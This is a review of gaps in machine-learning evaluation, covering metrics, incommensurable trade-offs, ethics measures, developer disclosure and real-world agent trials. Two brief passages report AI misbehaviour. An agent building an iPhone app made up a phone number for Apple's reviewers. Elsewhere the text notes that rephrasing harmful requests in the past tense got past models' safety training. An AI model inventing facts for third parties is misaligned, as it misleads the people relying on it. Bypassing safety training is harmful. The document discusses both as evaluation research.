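According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarianism combines eleven distinct claims, most of which a philosopher can accept or reject separately. One is that only the consequences of the act itself matter, not those of its motive or of a general rule. Consequentialists who reject this claim can condemn taking data without consent because a general practice of doing so would have bad effects. Others count violations of rights as bad outcomes in themselves. Hutchinson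 and co-authors have a narrow version of consequentialism in mind, since they say that machine learning researchers focus on direct consequences and pay little attention to motives and rules. "Only the direct effects of using the model count" would have been a more accurate name for the assumption.

Part of their point still holds after the correction, because some people think using data without consent is wrong whatever happens afterwards, and measuring the app's effects could not resolve that objection.

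The paper then moves from consequentialism to "the greatest good for the greatest number", a slogan for utilitarianism, which is only one kind of consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the slogan misleading even for utilitarianism, because utilitarians compare totals, and a large loss to a few people can outweigh small gains to many. Other consequentialists give extra weight to people who are worse off. The average over people doesn't appear in the paper's notation until the fourth step, so equal weighting can't be part of the first.

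Accuracy wouldn't satisfy even a utilitarian. Suppose the app saves 999 people one minute each and sends one person to hospital. A utilitarian would weigh about 17 hours of saved time against the hospital stay, but accuracy would be 99.9% however serious the illness. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues against accuracy on consequentialist grounds, because it gives every error the same weight.

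The six assumptions still reduce fitness for use to accuracy if the first is given a narrower name, but the name affects what an evaluator does next. An evaluator who wants to take training costs into account can still judge by consequences and only has to count more of them.

### Choosing between models without a common scale

If harms can't be put on one scale, it is unclear how a developer can choose between two models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

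*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the difficulty sharper. It concerns AI systems that must act on conflicting values, and argues that any choice between such values needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human judgement each time. A developer choosing a model has the same three options. Suppose there are three candidates for the grocery app:

| | Products identified | Dangerous allergen mistakes per 1,000 photographs |
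|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 1.0 |
| Model B | 90% | 0.1 |
| Model C | 88% | 0.5 |

Model C is worse than model B on both counts, so the developer can reject it without putting the two counts on a common scale. Per 1,000 photographs, model A identifies 50 more products than model B and makes 0.9 more dangerous mistakes. A developer who says that model A is better has implicitly judged a dangerous mistake to be no worse than about 56 unidentified products. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that a careful evaluation may rank the candidates only partially, and that people may then have to make a judgement and be accountable for it.

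Whether such a decision can be justified depends on the standard. On one view, a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, so if models A and B are incommensurable, neither qualifies. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that no alternative be better, which allows either. Sen's standard answers the objection, but applying it one replacement at a time can lead to a worse model. The developer could replace model A with model B, and later replace model B with a model D that identifies 94% of products and makes 1.2 dangerous mistakes. Neither replacement is a change for the worse by this standard, yet model D is worse than model A on both counts. The developer can avoid this by comparing each candidate with every model still available, not just the one in use.

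Philosophers disagree about whether incommensurable values exist. Some think hard comparisons only reflect ignorance or the vagueness of the word "better". The developer doesn't need to settle this, because reporting allergen mistakes separately is useful whichever view is right. Consequentialists don't need a single scale, and some accept incommensurable values, so the quantifiability assumption does not follow from the first assumption, consequentialism.

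It is also hard to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A developer can ask one user whether 50 more identified products are worth the extra risk. But if a user with no allergies prefers model A and a user with a severe allergy prefers model B, as may happen, their choices don't show whose preference is stronger. The objection is right that nobody can choose between the models without making a trade-off, but that doesn't mean the trade-off belongs inside a metric, where users can't see it.

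### Whether anyone makes all six assumptions

Few developers would claim that accuracy alone shows an app is ready for use. Hutchinson and colleagues anticipate the charge that they are attacking a straw man. They reply that even sophisticated evaluations drop one or two of the assumptions and keep the rest, and they give three examples:

- Some robustness evaluations test models under distribution shift. They reject test data validity and keep the other five assumptions.
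- Some sensitivity evaluations make small changes to the input and see how the predictions change, but still use accuracy as the metric. They reject only input myopia.
- Some fairness evaluations compare recall or precision between groups of people. They reject input myopia and equivalent failures.

The grocery study fits this pattern. Garg and colleagues asked blind people what they needed, used blind people's photographs, and separated the results by type of flaw. But they scored each caption as right or wrong, so a missing brand name counted as much as a mistake about an allergen.

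The reply is convincing as a warning that fixing one part of an evaluation leaves the others unchanged. It is weaker as evidence about people who choose models for use, because the survey of 200 papers covered mostly learner-centric work. A researcher who reports accuracy to compare learning methods makes no claim about fitness for use and so needs none of the six assumptions. Finding out what people assume when they choose a model would require studying those people, and "Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice" calls for more research of that kind.

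Accuracy has remained popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common metric for evaluating models that give yes-or-no answers, with a share of over 50%. One of the two was FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that had published *Evaluation Gaps* two years earlier.

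### Doubts about F-score and AUROC

Replacing accuracy with another common metric may not help. Hutchinson and colleagues question whether the F-score and AUROC are consistent with judging a model by its usefulness.

Flores and colleagues supply a standard for comparison. Suppose the grocery app warns users about products that contain peanuts. Let a false alarm cost c and a missed peanut product cost 1 − c. The expected loss, which they call regret, is

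regret = c × (share of false alarms) + (1 − c) × (share of misses)

where both shares are of all products. If c is ½, accuracy equals 1 − 2 × regret, so the most accurate model is also the least costly one. If a product has a probability p of containing peanuts, a warning costs (1 − p) × c on average and silence costs p × (1 − c), so the app should warn whenever p is greater than c. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.01 and the app should warn at any probability above 1%. To maximise accuracy, it would have to wait until the probability passed 50%.

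The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean is suitable for averaging two speeds, but precision is a share of the warnings and recall a share of the peanut products, and Hutchinson and colleagues compare averaging them to mixing "apples and oranges". As a result, a correct warning doesn't always add the same amount to the F-score, even though each one may matter equally to the people eating the food. If 20 products in a test contain peanuts and the app raises 4 false alarms, catching a third peanut product raises the F1 score from 15% to 22%, while catching a thirteenth raises it from 67% to 70%.

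To compute AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic", an evaluator lowers the model's warning threshold step by step, plots recall against the false positive rate, and measures the area under the curve. The area equals the probability that the model gives a random peanut product a higher score than a random peanut-free one. It describes how well the model ranks products, but an app has to use a particular threshold.

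Suppose one model can catch 90% of peanut products while flagging 10% of the safe ones, and another can catch every peanut product while flagging 30% of the safe ones. If straight lines join these points to the corners of the plot, the first model has the higher AUROC, 0.90 against 0.85. But to catch 99% of peanut products, the first model would have to flag 91% of the safe ones and the second only 30%, so a user with a severe allergy needs the second. For applications, the 2022 paper favors pairs of precision and recall at a range of thresholds, and it raises the question of whether the F-score and AUROC are better left to learner-centric evaluation.

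Flores and colleagues add another objection to AUROC, from the statistician David Hand. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities, AUROC reflects an average of regret over different values of c, but the model's own scores determine the weight of each value. Evaluators who compare two models by AUROC may therefore be judging them by different costs.

Even so, they find that AUROC has a practical use beyond learner-centric evaluation. A hospital with limited intensive-care beds has to pick the patients who need them most, and may not know in advance how many beds will be free. It needs a model that ranks patients well, and AUROC is a reasonable way to choose one. The peanut app has no such quota, and should warn about every product that is risky enough.

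## Evaluating a model in its context, and what evaluators do now

Even a well-chosen metric depends only on a model's answers and the labels. To account for what metrics leave out, Hutchinson and colleagues propose a remedy for each of the eight evaluation gaps they identify, and further methods for applications where the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also ask evaluators to write down the assumptions they can't avoid, and say that even a few comments from people the model affects can supplement the numbers.

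### What the 2022 paper recommends

Some of the remedies need no test data. Hutchinson and colleagues want evaluators to examine how developers built a model and its datasets, and to ask whether any model would be morally acceptable for the job. One objection to a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for instance, is that it bases the prediction on what other people did. Evaluators should also check whether the model meets social obligations, using human rights assessments, audits against the organisation's declared principles, and tests for leaks of private data.

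Other remedies concern the people and systems around the model. Evaluators should measure the energy and computing power it needs and study how people will work with it. They should also value stability when one model replaces another. Suppose an old and a new grocery app each identify 90 of the same 100 products. If they fail on entirely different products, the new app will miss 10 that users had relied on the old one to recognise, even though its accuracy is the same.

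Evaluators also need to examine the labels. If seven annotators find a joke harmless and three find it insulting, a majority vote labels it "harmless", and a model that gives the same answer is scored as correct. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend splitting the labels by the annotators' backgrounds, which could show whether the three who felt insulted share a background. Sometimes nobody can supply a label. For example, a bank that refuses a loan because a model predicts default never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

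They recommend breaking down results by type of input, including social groups and rare cases, and by type of failure. Evaluators should report several measures and describe harms that no metric captures, such as the loss of human contact when an app replaces a helper. They should also document the source and known biases of the test data, and draw only modest conclusions from small samples. If a test of 30 sentences finds no gender bias, for example, the model could still show bias on almost 10% of such sentences.

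Hutchinson and colleagues don't try these remedies on a real model, estimate their cost, or say which to do first. An evaluator with two weeks and a small budget can't apply them all and needs some way to choose among them.

### Who wants the evaluation, and why

In 1995 Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers, who worked on evaluating language-processing systems, called for evaluators to settle the remit of an evaluation before designing it. Hutchinson and colleagues adapt Sparck Jones and Galliers's questionnaire to machine learning. The evaluator first identifies whose interests prompted the evaluation, who will use the results, and whether the perspective is financial, administrative, scientific or that of the task itself. The evaluator then decides what to find out, how exhaustive to be, and what yardstick to use, such as an ideal or an attainable level. The evaluator works out the details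 of the design last, including the model's purpose and surroundings, the factors to vary, the metrics and the data.

The answers can change the whole test. If the maker of the grocery app wants to know whether to release a new version, it would naturally compare it with the old one. If a charity for blind people wants to know whether to recommend the app, it may be better to compare the app with a sighted helper, and the test might follow people as they cook a meal. Both could be right if the maker found an improvement of three points and the charity found the app too unreliable to recommend.

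People who skip this step can misunderstand each other. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and noticed that different groups use "capability evaluations" to mean different things. Developers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe to release, while companies that might adopt it want to know whether it can automate particular tasks. A high score for finding software flaws could therefore worry a regulator but please a company that wants to automate that work.

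### Choosing test cases and comparing models

Labels cost money, so active testing aims to learn more from each one. The tester labels a few examples, works out which others would be most informative, labels those, and repeats. Suppose 90% of the photographs that people take are clear, and the grocery app gets 2% of them wrong. The other 10% are flawed, and the app gets 40% of those wrong, so its overall error rate is 5.8%. If the tester estimates that rate from 1,000 random photographs, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. If the tester instead labels 720 clear photographs and 280 flawed ones, and weights the two error rates by 0.9 and 0.1, the margin shrinks to 1.1 points. A random sample would need almost 1,800 photographs to match that.

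Hutchinson and colleagues write that active testing gives a better estimate than a random sample of the same size, but this depends on choosing the right examples to label. A tester who labelled 900 flawed photographs and 100 clear ones would have a margin of error of 2.5 points, which is wider than a random sample would give.

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest adversarial testing when evaluators know little about how people will use a model. In these tests, people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs. A failed attack is only weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that the results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they try, and whether the model has access to tools. Researchers have got past models' safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

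A ranking can also be partial because models suit different users. Suppose two models for the grocery app identify the following shares of products:

| | People who take clear photographs | People who take flawed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 97% | 70% |
| Model Q | 92% | 80% |

Neither model is better for both groups. The average would be higher for model P if fewer than a third of users take flawed photographs, and for model Q if more do. Hutchinson and colleagues point to research on fair division for rules that give more weight to the people with the worst outcomes. The most extreme of these, maximin, ranks models only by the result for the worst-off group, so it ranks model Q first. But it would rank a third model that identifies 81% for everyone above Q, even though that model raises the rate by one point for one group and lowers it by eleven for the other. Choosing the rule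 is itself an ethical decision, and the people affected may reasonably want a say in it.

### Whether ethics measures close the gaps

Researchers have tried to bring values into evaluation by measuring them. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, including Rostamzadeh, reviewed these efforts in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which shares its main title with the benchmark review by Bean and colleagues. They collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers. Each measure is meant to assess an AI system against one or more of eleven ethical principles. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about 90%. Few measures address dignity, sustainability or responsibility.

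The team borrowed its terms from safety engineering. A measure puts a number on an attribute of a system, and a criterion sets the acceptable range. A value outside that range signals a hazard, which may lead to harm. For a loan model, the measure might be one group's approval rate divided by another's, and the criterion might be the common rule of thumb that this ratio should be at least 80%. If the lender approves 50% of one group and 35% of the other, the ratio is 70%, which signals a hazard. Harm occurs when the lender turns away somebody who would have repaid and who then loses the chance to buy a home.

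Rismani and colleagues also recorded which part of the system each measure assesses. Some measures assess more than one part, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Part of the system | Measures | Share of the 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| Users' interaction with outputs | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 128 | 16.2% |

Few measures cover the whole system, and most of those concern energy and emissions. Only 213 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, so for most measures a reader can't tell which score should stop a release. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers empirically tracing a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. They also found no discussion of how to use a measure for long-term monitoring, except in a few papers on environmental effects.

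A developer can therefore add a fairness score and a privacy score to a report and still ignore the system's context. The measures of how users interact with a system come closer to capturing that context, but many rely on what people say about the system, and users may trust a system that gives bad advice.

The review's database search covers papers from January 2017 to August 2023, so it misses most of the work on current chatbots. It also covers only computing research, so it may miss harms traced by doctors or sociologists. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures independently, but the lead author handled most of the rest, so small differences between categories deserve caution. Coding is less likely to explain why none of the 257 papers traced a harm.

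### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers disclose about general-purpose models. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside groups. The scores cover seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 means a source reports nothing on a subject, and 3 means it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation.

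Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Selection may explain part of the difference. When the team searched for outside studies, it included only peer-reviewed papers. A group that publishes a paper on bias has usually measured bias, while a developer gets a zero for every subject it leaves out. The scores also measure the detail of the reporting rather than the quality of the test, so a clear account of a poor test can get a 3.

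Outside groups can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power the training took or what the moderators earned. Just 8.06% of developers' release reports covered data and moderation labour. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.0 for the five models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.27 for the 22 released in the same quarter of 2025. The average for bias reporting fell from 1.4 to 0.32 over the same period, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

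Developers had reported environmental costs before, so the environmental figures suggest that their priorities affect what they report, as does the difficulty of measuring. Reuel and colleagues heard similar explanations when they interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but they cast doubt on whether better measures alone would lead to fuller reports.

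### Models without a single context

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" in a related sense, to mean the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its behaviour in the real world. They give three causes: benchmarks often fail to measure what they are meant to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers can't foresee every way a model may fail. For example, language models trained to sound warmer made more errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, although their benchmark scores hardly changed.

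*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists narrowing the difference between estimated and real-world properties as a priority. But a perfect forecast of a model's behaviour would not show whether its developer had permission to use the training data. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on emerging risks from the most capable systems and leave out bias, privacy and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered. The gap they describe therefore covers a narrower range of concerns than the 2022 paper.

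That paper's advice is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. It calls for evaluators to study the context, but a language model has no single context. One customer may use it to search legal documents and another to write stories for children. Reuel and colleagues note that developers of base models often lack the knowledge needed to evaluate a particular application. Bengio and colleagues add that developers and regulators struggle even to keep track of which applications depend on a model.

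The objection implies that no single evaluation before release can settle whether a model is fit for every use. It doesn't excuse developers from reporting where the data came from, what the workers earned and how much energy the training used, since they can report these without knowing how the model will be applied. Developers that host their own models can also learn about uses from conversation logs, as OpenAI does when it simulates deployment. These logs show the model's replies but not what the user did next, and a developer who publishes a model for others to run may have no logs.

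*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests matching evaluations to each organisation's role. Developers of language models would run some tests, and companies that deploy the models would run others. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to companies that can't retrain the model and may have no evaluation staff.

### Evaluation by companies that use a model

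van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models that other companies trained. Their products included a system for writing up medical conversations and a voice assistant for cars. Seventeen described collecting feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 12 began with "vibe checks", in which they try out a system informally and judge whether the answers seem right. Thirteen also used automated tests, but one called general benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product in question.

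These people know the context that developers lack, but 17 of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. One user found a training chatbot patronising, and the team didn't know whether to change its instructions, its persona or the length of its answers. A product with six adjustable parts and three settings for each has 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many to try on users. Another interviewee had asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product that scored badly on how well it used its source documents, and nobody answered. They had no criterion for judging the score, and most of the papers that Rismani and colleagues reviewed also reported a measure without one.

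van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. Such checks are a good way to discover what to measure. They are weaker as evidence that a product suits its users, because developers tend to notice what bothers people like themselves. The team behind the training chatbot had not found it patronising.

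One interviewee's team had a more systematic method. It lists outcomes it wants to prevent, turns them into requirements, and links every test to a requirement, so that a failed test shows which requirement the product has missed. This is close to an evaluation remit, and it lets the team see why a result matters even when the technical cause is unclear. The sample is small and the interviews date from early 2025, so they can't show how common these practices are now.

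### Evaluation in real settings

Outside researchers can also test a system where people will use it. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend giving AI agents a few long, realistic tasks and studying the records of what they do. In their first trial, an agent developed a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Developing the app accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

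The researchers read the records and found that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass or fail result would have hidden. But one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are hard to repeat, need expert judges and can't cleanly rank models. They use these trials mainly for early warning of what agents can do. A company deciding whether to rely on an agent would also need to know how often it fails and who bears the consequences.

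Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want evaluators to measure the effect on people directly. They define a system's utility as

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

with separate results for each kind of user, goal and setting. Suppose junior programmers could solve 60% of a set of problems before they got an AI assistant. Six months later they solve 80% with it and 55% without it. The assistant helps them while they use it, but their own skill seems to have slipped by five points. The comparison still needs a control group. If similar programmers without the assistant improved from 60% to 70%, the cost to the first group's own skill is closer to 15 points.

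Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their method with an invented company and have not tested it, but their real cases show why someone should look at outcomes. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. A hospital can discover this because it learns which patients had sepsis, information that a developer who sees only the alerts lacks.
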